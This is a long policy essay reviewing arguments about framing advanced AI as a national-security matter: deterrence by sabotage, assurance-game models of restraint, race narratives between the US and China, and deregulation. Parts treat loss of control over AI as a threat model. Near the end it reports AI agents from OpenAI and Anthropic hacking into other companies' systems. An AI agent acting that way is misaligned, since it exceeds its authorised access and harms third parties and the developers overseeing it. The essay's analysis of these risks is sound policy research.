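They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They think this is the most likely way for one country to gain a large lead, and also a likely way for everyone to lose control. The proposal therefore draws on fear of the technology as well as fear of rivals.

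MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence mostly in name, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the developer loses the project either way.

Threats give states a reason to negotiate inspections. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its data centres are harmless, and a state that fears a rival's secret project has a reason to want to inspect the rival's facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept verification without such a pressing reason. They also doubt that wary rivals would agree to a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. The possible measures they list include checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted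 inspections of data centres.

**Would it deter anyone?** Rehman and other RAND researchers, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja report, argue that halting an AI programme costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme in both cases. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that winning the race is worth V, that rivals succeed in stopping the project with probability p, and that the attempt costs c. Let R be what the state gets if it holds back. Holding back is better only if

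R > (1 − p)V − c

If V is 100 and c is 5, and a state that holds back gets nothing (R = 0), sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter it. If the state can keep its ordinary AI industry and R is 20, sabotage has to work more than 75% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the RAND critics fits this arithmetic. They would aim the threat at recursion and leave less risky research alone, which raises R, and they note that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which raises c. But R also depends on the rival's restraint, and may fall well below zero for a state that holds back while its rival secretly continues.

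AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, examines whether states would detect a rival's dangerous progress in time. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. An intelligence service could miss a breakthrough altogether. It could also see a bid for dominance in a stockpile of chips meant only for a national cloud service, and so prompt an unjustified attack. Spying on a laboratory is hard to distinguish from stealing its methods, so observation can itself cause a crisis. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence also requires some level of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt before it is too late.

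According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence would probably slow AI down for a while without halting it, and could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Arnold describes how each side might attack because it expects the other to attack first.

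Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since states would probably spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. But a doctrine that makes sabotage respectable and discourages governments from hardening their data centres too much could raise the odds of an attack as well as lower them. Whether it does more good than harm depends largely on whether inspections begin before the first serious misjudgement, and the theory gives little reason to be confident that they will.

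Some security specialists at RAND seek the stability MAIM is meant to provide, but without its threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare for AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Making the industry harder to cripple conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy requires less of rivals than MAIM does, but gives them less reason to negotiate inspections.

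If MAIM describes how states behave, we should expect governments to restrain the projects that rivals can see and sabotage, and to be less careful with hidden or well-protected ones. If governments instead showed restraint after accidents, and extended it to hidden projects, that would suggest they feared the technology more than sabotage by rivals.

### Would faster progress be safer?

If poor visibility makes deterrence dangerous, one possible response is to shorten the time it lasts. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger lies in a long "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is. They then assume the worst, as Jervis's security dilemma predicts. Faster development could help if the main players could observe it and form similar expectations.

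Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, including how the other side would interpret them. Developers in different countries would keep their own systems but follow common rules for testing them and presenting the results. If rivals' forecasts agreed even in part, diplomats would have some common ground.

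Most of the benefit seems to come from transparency rather than speed. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. A slower but equally open programme would offer the same reassurance and leave more time to respond. Kreps also concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not.

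Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger. In 2025 companies gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, but two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage attributes part of this change to tighter competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, Kreps's fast and open race is not really possible.

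The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On Brundage's timetable, the ambiguous period is already short, so shortening it further would achieve little.

Kreps's argument only partly supports security framing. Kreps starts from crises and miscalculation between states but recommends treating AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon, which few national-security agencies would do by habit. Researchers could test the argument by comparing periods in which capabilities grew at similar rates but companies and governments disclosed different amounts. If alarm and threats fell when disclosure rose, greater visibility would explain the drop.

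### Talks as a source of intelligence

At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, Jeannette Chu gave hawks a security reason to attend talks, which they often see as a favour to the rival. Chu was the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chow quotes Chu as calling dialogue with Chinese officials "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". In Chu's view, Washington can use talks to learn where China is going with AI, how it is getting there and what has failed, and to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. According to Chow, former senior officials responsible for China affairs thought that even dialogue for its own sake would serve American security.

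This argument is useful inside a government because officials can accept it without believing that the other side is sincere. But Chinese officials can read it too, and a delegation that expects its hosts to look for weaknesses will say little and may leave its best engineers at home. The argument also gives hawks a reason to keep meeting but not to sign anything, so talks could continue for years without a commitment. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the presidents' summit in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

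People with experience of unofficial talks put more weight on shared dangers. In the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years of "track II" dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without negotiating for their governments. They discuss the value of sustained contact during strategic competition and both sides' concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Because both sides have these concerns, a delegation can both offer and learn something in talks.

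Chu's reason for talking would apply even if AI were harmless, because intelligence about a rival's technology is always useful. The effect of the framing is therefore easier to isolate here than in the other cases. Officials persuaded by this argument should have supported talks before April 2026, when there was less to fear. If most hawks changed their minds only after Mythos, the danger probably persuaded them, and the intelligence argument gave them a respectable way to explain the change.

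### Joint work among allies

Zelikow and colleagues want to organise international cooperation in three circles, each larger than the last.

| Circle | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI defence | The United States, Britain and selected allies | Secret evaluation of the worst threats, and countermeasures |
| Producers and suppliers | Countries that make advanced AI or its hardware, possibly including China | Safety standards, and perhaps shared benefits in return for safeguards |
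| Wider international community | Any interested country, including China | Scientific assessment and broad access to AI's benefits |

The smallest circle would grow out of existing cooperation between the British and American institutes, which had already tested models from three leading companies before release. Members would have to be "ready, willing, and able". The paper advises against simply adopting the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because it developed around a different task, intercepting signals.

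The second circle depends on the supply chain. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware behind advanced AI outside China. They could offer other countries the benefits of safe AI if those countries regulated it at home, and could use export controls to enforce the bargain. Zelikow and colleagues think this idea is worth considering but don't endorse it, because governments had not yet settled their own relations with the companies that control the technology. For the widest circle, they point to the international scientific report on AI safety, which was chaired by Yoshua Bengio and had a panel from thirty countries, including China.

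They start with a small group because they think universal controls have a poor record. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and that companies hold the key AI capabilities.

Some officials wanted to keep China out of meetings between AI safety institutes because part of the research was sensitive. If allies do the secret work separately, as this design proposes, that objection is much weaker, and China can attend the wider meetings. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China into the suppliers' group if it set up its own institute.

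Chinese officials may not find the invitation attractive. The Hoover paper's stated aim is to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, and the suppliers' main tool would be export controls like those Washington already uses against China. Beijing would be joining a group whose leading members met elsewhere to prepare against it. The proposal is therefore much clearer about how allies could work together than about why a rival would join them.

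Even allies did not always need the security label to cooperate. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The label probably adds access to secrets, because governments rarely share classified threat assessments for the sake of product safety. The release of Mythos offers a way to test whether the framing matters, since allied governments learned of the same capabilities at about the same time. If it does, the governments that describe China as a threat should have joined the secret work most readily. Governments whose banks and power grids were easiest to attack should have been the most eager if the danger matters more, whatever they thought of China.

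## Why might security framing fuel an arms race?

A government that treats AI as a security matter may gain funding, secret testing and closer cooperation with allies, but its rival can see much of this. Critics think the result is a spiral in which one government declares that a rival's AI threatens the nation's survival, then spends more, keeps its work secret and restricts what the rival can buy. The rival can't tell what the secret work is for, so it assumes the worst and does much the same. The first government then cites this response as proof that the threat was real.

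Events since 2017 fit this description fairly well. That year China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American defence and technology circles noticed at once, and some compared the contest to the space race. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

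Americans can see this sequence as starting with the Chinese plan, and Chinese officials with the chip controls, so each side can sincerely believe that it is only responding.

### How talk of a race could start one

The argument that race talk is dangerous in itself goes back to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018). Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of the race story as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The story can do harm even if there is no close race, because a laboratory may skip tests if it wrongly believes a rival is close behind. They thought the story also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China announcing its AI ambitions.

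Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). The fiction is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The story is dangerous because it could come true if enough people in both countries act on it.

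The article in Transformer, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, names some of those who have promoted the idea of an AI race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the "AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Other companies have cited the race when asking for lighter regulation.

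All this establishes a motive, but a warning can be profitable and still be true. Transformer accepts that some of the promoters are sincere. A better reason for suspicion is that companies know far more than Congress does about how close anyone is to AGI. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier lobbies that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged information and stood to gain from confrontation.

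Verity Harding, who ran global public policy at Google DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, objects most to describing AI as a weapon. Governments share safety lessons about aircraft because a crash anywhere is bad for everyone, but no government helps an enemy build a more reliable missile. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Harding argues that if leaders think they are in a life-or-death race with no clear end, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

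In an interview titled *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), Harding says the arms race metaphor pushes smaller countries to align with one superpower, perhaps against their own interests. Harding says it also gets governments out of the habit of cooperating, and compares cooperation to a muscle that withers without exercise.

Harding prefers to compare AI competition to the Space Race, which was also a contest between superpowers. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which summarises a collection of essays that Harding led, she accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI. She wants a form of competition that leaves room for common rules.

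There is a little direct evidence that American language has an effect in China. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opened with the claim that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at an AI conference in Shanghai at the time, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Security framing may help American hawks accept talks, as its defenders claim, while making things harder for the Chinese officials and scientists who want those talks to succeed.

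Talk of a race doesn't always rule out negotiation, however. In spring 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within about a week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

### When does restraint pay?

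A small model helps show when framing would matter. Suppose two governments each choose whether to race towards the most dangerous kinds of AI or hold back. The numbers are invented and represent how good each result is for the government making the choice.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, but each would rather race than be the only one holding back. This makes it an assurance game. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice if

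4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

A government therefore has to be more than 67% confident that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. That threshold is F ÷ (F + G). F, for fear, is how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race together (here 2 − 0 = 2). G, for gain, is how much better joint restraint is than racing alone (here 4 − 3 = 1). Security framing can change either F or G, depending on what speakers say the threat is.

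| What the framing changes | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 (67%) |
| Falling behind looks worse | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 6/7 (86%) |
| Any race looks worse for both countries | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Both of these | 4 | 2 | 1 | −5 | 3/4 (75%) |
| Winning looks better | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never |

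The second row shows national securitisation. If officials persuade their country that coming second would be a catastrophe, F rises from 2 to 6, and a level of trust that was sufficient before no longer is. The third row shows macrosecuritisation. A system that escapes human control would endanger both countries whichever of them built it, so every result that involves a race gets worse by 1. This raises G but leaves F unchanged, so restraint becomes worthwhile at even odds.

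In the fourth row, a government warns about both the rival and the technology, as many do. The threshold is then 75%, higher than if the government had said nothing. With these numbers, the shared danger would have to subtract 2 points instead of 1 to cancel out the added fear of the rival.

The last row may be the most worrying. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If leaders come to value victory more than mutual restraint, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint isn't worthwhile even for a leader who is confident that the rival will hold back.

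The spiral can start when only one side changes its mind. Suppose each government is 75% confident that the other will hold back, and so both do. Then a campaign in one country convinces its leaders that falling behind would be disastrous. They now need 86% confidence to hold back, so they start to race. The rival's leaders still have their original payoffs and would have preferred to keep holding back, but their confidence in the first country, p, is now zero, so they race too. Each country's payoff falls from 4 to 2, and the people who ran the campaign can cite the rival's racing as proof that they were right.

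Real leaders don't make these calculations, and framing probably changes p, each side's confidence that the other will hold back, as well as the payoffs. A speech about a rival bent on domination makes its audience less confident that the rival will hold back, and gives the rival reason to doubt that the speaker will. A speech about shared danger could raise p, but only if foreign officials believe it, and it might lower p if they think it is a trick to slow them down.

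### Can the case for racing survive its own assumptions?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two assumptions behind the argument for an American race to superintelligence and considers what would follow if both were true. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage large enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that governments are rational, know what is at stake and want above all to survive.

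They expect three dangers, starting with war. Like the supporters of deterrence by sabotage, they think China might see an American project as a threat to its existence and attack the data centres before the project was finished. Stronger security wouldn't solve this problem. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but an attack would then be Beijing's main remaining option.

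The United States could escape this danger in three ways, none of them promising:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against.
- Washington might hide the project, which would be difficult given the data centres, electricity and researchers involved.
- China might hold its fire because it thought it could win, which would require a very close race.

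If China would refrain from attacking only while the race is close, one of the most common arguments for racing is undermined. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its AI systems controllable, but in a close race it would have no such lead.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A new system gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for others to catch up. Engineers would then have very little time to adapt their methods of control, and competition would push money away from safety research. Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control becomes more likely if the racers' own assumptions hold, but they don't say how likely it is.

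The third danger is that the few people who controlled a system capable of overpowering foreign armies could also use it to overpower their fellow citizens. A country that raced to defend democracy could therefore lose its own democracy as a result of winning.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in an assurance game, and that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still keep the peace. In their payoff table, a country gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it shows restraint alone. By the formula above, restraint is the better choice if p, the probability that the other country also shows restraint, exceeds 1/9, or about 11%.

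This is less reassuring than it looks because a country that restrains itself alone scores only one point below a country in an all-out race, despite the assumption that a state sees being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome were worth −9 instead of 0, the threshold would be 56%.

Another example in the paper is even more demanding. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. According to the paper, a government focused on survival would go ahead unless it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. The example leaves out the danger of war, so it makes racing look safer than the rest of the paper does. It also suggests that an agreement gets harder to reach as one side gets closer to winning. How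 far an agreement can rely on imperfect inspections therefore depends a lot on what leaders fear about coming second, which national-security framing affects.

How broadly officials apply the framing also matters. Like Vaynman and Volpe, Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects, because such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and because no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They would be less hopeful if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. A government that treats all AI as a security matter would make this narrow treaty harder to separate from arms control for AI in general.

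Rendall and colleagues worry about losing the AI race, causing a war and losing control of AI. They consider the last danger new, because the weapons in earlier arms races could not themselves defeat the competing countries. They argue that a race would probably also encourage secrecy, making it harder for the public to debate the risks. It would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, although neither country gains if the other loses control. If several countries decide separately whether a system is safe enough to build, the least cautious one determines whether everyone faces the risk.

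The same article quotes a passage about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" from *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed deterrence by sabotage. Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind. This is an example of the second row of the table, since the technology is as dangerous as before but fear of the rival makes the risk seem worth taking.

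In response to Aschenbrenner's argument, Rendall and colleagues observe that a lead improves safety only if the government that has it wants to use it for that purpose, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. That is a fair criticism of one government, but it doesn't refute the general point that a country with a large lead can pause for longer than one whose rival is a week behind.

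### Is China racing?

The answer depends partly on what the race is for. The evidence that China is not racing to build AGI comes mainly from official documents and spending. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would need. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

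Chinese experts also disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent scientists think it will require a body that can act in the physical world. This view fits poorly with the American picture of two countries building ever larger language models to reach AGI first.

There is also evidence that China may be racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it, and China published its goal of leading the world in AI nine years ago. Public documents reveal little about secret projects, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

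The low spending is also ambiguous. It could mean that China doesn't want to race, or that it can't, because American controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less money, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale. If these shortages are the main reason for their restraint, it could end once chips become plentiful.

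Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that Washington is investing heavily in an arms race while Beijing increasingly competes through innovation and technology platforms. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, for example, and leads in open AI models. *AI and Arms Races*, from the American think tank CEPA, finds that measures of a race give mixed results but point to an American lead. It also warns that anyone can choose statistics to support any story.

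American officials also disagree about what it means to win the AI race. Many in the Biden administration feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a permanent advantage. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. Selling good chips to China makes no sense if the goal is to reach AGI first, but it could help spread American technology. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing to superintelligence either.

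The more common reply from supporters of a race, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, is that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, p is close to zero, American framing makes no difference and racing is the right choice in the model above. But Chinese behaviour under American chip controls isn't a good test of this claim, which is about how China would respond to American restraint.

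American companies and officials have talked about an AI race with China since about 2017, yet the critics' best evidence is that China isn't racing. This weakens the claim that such talk easily provokes a race. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. Escalation may be slow, or Chinese leaders may respond more to chip controls and military spending than to speeches. In the second case, the danger would lie more in the measures that security framing helps to justify than in the words themselves.

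### A military competition that isn't an arms race

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "arms race" but shares many of the critics' fears. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) points out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon.

Scharre applies a definition proposed by the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979, in which an arms race occurs when two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 20 or 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 he told the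 interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1%, and that the real competition was over which armed forces could learn to use AI well.

The figures may soon change. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in October that Secretary Hegseth wanted $50 billion to expand autonomous and robotic systems. That is nearly 5% of the president's 2027 request, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts at roughly $1.07 trillion. The $50 billion is only a request, though, and much of it would pay for airframes and motors.

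Even so, total American defence spending probably doesn't meet Wallace's test. The Pentagon's budget was a little over $700 billion in 2020, so a rise to $1.07 trillion in 2027 would mean average growth of about 6% a year before adjusting for inflation. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, and a sudden jump may not show up in an average. Wallace's definition also requires China's spending to rise abnormally at the same time.

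Wallace's test measures total military spending, so it would miss a government that moved money from tanks to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's request for AI, which covers much less than the $5 billion estimate, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year, according to Transformer. A rival would notice this kind of growth, although a small budget can grow quickly without much strategic effect.

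Scharre thinks military competition in AI could leave everyone worse off even without extraordinary spending. In his example from the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

If one army lets machines choose and attack targets, its opponent may have to do the same or react too slowly. A war could then escalate beyond the control of commanders on both sides, even if none of them wanted it to. Stock markets have already had "flash crashes", in which trading programs drive prices down within moments. Exchanges use circuit breakers to stop trading when this happens, but no one has the authority to stop the fighting between two armies.

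Security framing might lead rivals to race to put untested systems into service. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft that crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Because of schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The example is good evidence that armed forces cut corners on new technology, but the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Fear of China would add to this existing pressure, but it is hard to say by how much.

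Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception could prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. He thinks talk of an arms race makes this problem worse, so he advises governments to avoid claiming there is one and to signal their commitment to safety by spending money on safety research and test facilities. A rival has more reason to believe a government that has paid for careful testing than one that only promises it.

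Scharre praises the National Security Commission on AI for including a chapter in its report on the risks of AI in warfare, and he doesn't ask governments to stop describing military AI as a security issue. The commission wanted the United States to tell other countries that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident. The same report mentioned China hundreds of times and called for far more military spending, so a single document can warn about both a rival and a danger the two countries share. The model above suggests that the balance between these warnings matters, and that the one about the rival could easily outweigh the other.

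### Separating the words from the rivalry

Harding and Scharre both accept that countries will compete over AI however it is framed, so the question is how much security framing adds to that competition. Katzke and Futerman, Rendall and colleagues, and Scharre rely on logic, history and published documents. Measuring the effect of the framing would require changing it while keeping the facts the same, and none of them does this.

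A survey experiment could test which part of the model the framing affects. Researchers would give every participant the same description of a new AI system and randomly vary one paragraph. Some would read that a rival is close to building the system, others that it could escape anyone's control, and a comparison group would read neither. The researchers would then ask how bad it would be to fall behind, how bad any race would be and how likely the rival is to hold back. The first two answers correspond to the payoffs and the third to p. Participants would also say whether they supported secrecy, more spending or a treaty with inspections.

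The study would need participants in both countries, because the spiral depends on how people in each country respond to statements made in the other. Chinese participants could read one of two versions of an American official's speech, one about a rival and the other about shared danger, and then estimate how likely the United States was to hold back. If the rival version lowered their estimate and the shared-danger version raised it, that would give some experimental support to the third step of the spiral. If both versions lowered it, Chinese readers would probably be reacting more to the speaker than to the threat described.

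Even a clear result would have limits, because ordinary citizens don't set defence budgets and one paragraph is a weak substitute for years of speeches. Officials would be better participants, but few would answer frankly.

As another test, researchers could compare the Chinese government's decisions after American speeches that brought no new restrictions with its decisions after restrictions that got little publicity. A stronger reaction to the restrictions would mean that softer language alone would do little to slow the arms race.

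## Does security framing strengthen or weaken AI rules at home?

A government can't keep a promise to other countries to restrain AI unless it can restrain the companies that build it. If the United States agreed to share with China any test results showing that an AI system is dangerous, it would first need a way to get those results from OpenAI or Google. A good test of security framing is therefore whether it strengthens or weakens domestic rules.

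The American record supports both sides, because presidents have used national security to help justify a binding AI rule and its later removal. The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Trump gave national security as one of his reasons for revoking the order.

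### Win first, regulate later

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk, and the country can write the rules from a position of strength once its lead is secure. Unlike the many critics who reject the idea of a race altogether, Abiri accepts it for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer.

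Much of the evidence comes from American politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

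AI companies made similar arguments in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported the aim of American dominance and warned that an energy shortage might force developers to move abroad.

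These submissions show that companies use the security argument, but not that it changes policy. A company that dislikes a rule will use whichever argument it thinks will work. As Abiri notes, Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing already included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also cited security when they asked for more government involvement. They wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly and to share classified intelligence about threats.

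The lack of a federal AI law has other explanations. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed "elusive" consensus and technology that had made earlier proposals obsolete. Meanwhile, state legislatures have kept passing narrower laws, such as those on chatbots and automated decisions.

Abiri sees a comparable pattern in China, though the evidence there is more circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. The final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments, the duty to file algorithms with the authorities and the demand that output reflect "core socialist values". Competing with the United States gave officials a reason to drop the licences, but they also had reason to keep control of content to protect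 the Communist Party's own security. They can call both aims security, so the effect on regulation depends on what they think is in danger.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri rejects all three assumptions that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down, and that the lead is worth the extra danger.

According to the article, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Permanently giving up oversight is a large sacrifice for an advantage that disappears so fast. This argument is strong against people who expect a long economic contest, but weaker against those who expect AI systems to start improving themselves, because they think a lead of a few months could be decisive.

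On speed, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about liability, and that some companies say good governance streamlines their work. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, where studies generally find small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers had years to adapt to emission standards, while AI companies release new models every few months. Reporting a test result probably takes them little time, but waiting for a licence could delay them a lot.

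The third part of the argument concerns security itself, and the dangers differ by period:

- **In the near term**, the main threats are cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Deregulation removes disclosure duties, liability and checks on where content comes from.
- **In the medium term**, advanced models could guide small groups through the making of biological weapons. Governments would need to evaluate models and screen orders for synthetic DNA.
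- **In the long term**, developers racing towards artificial general intelligence would have strong reasons to neglect safety, and governments would lack the tools to keep such systems under human control.

If every country reasons this way, each removes safeguards because the others might, and all become more vulnerable. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation".

Rapid diffusion also creates a problem for Abiri's own case. If Chinese developers catch up within months, American safeguards on biology would delay the danger by only months, unless China adopted similar ones. DNA screening would remain more effective because it works regardless of which model the customer used. The argument supports some domestic rules more than others, and it gives governments a reason to want matching rules abroad.

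Events in 2026 gave the near-term warning some support. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The harm came from the companies' own systems rather than from a foreign enemy. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before one of these incidents, while executives pressed for faster testing. Haste seems to have contributed, but competition with China may have had little to do with it, since OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic.

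### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

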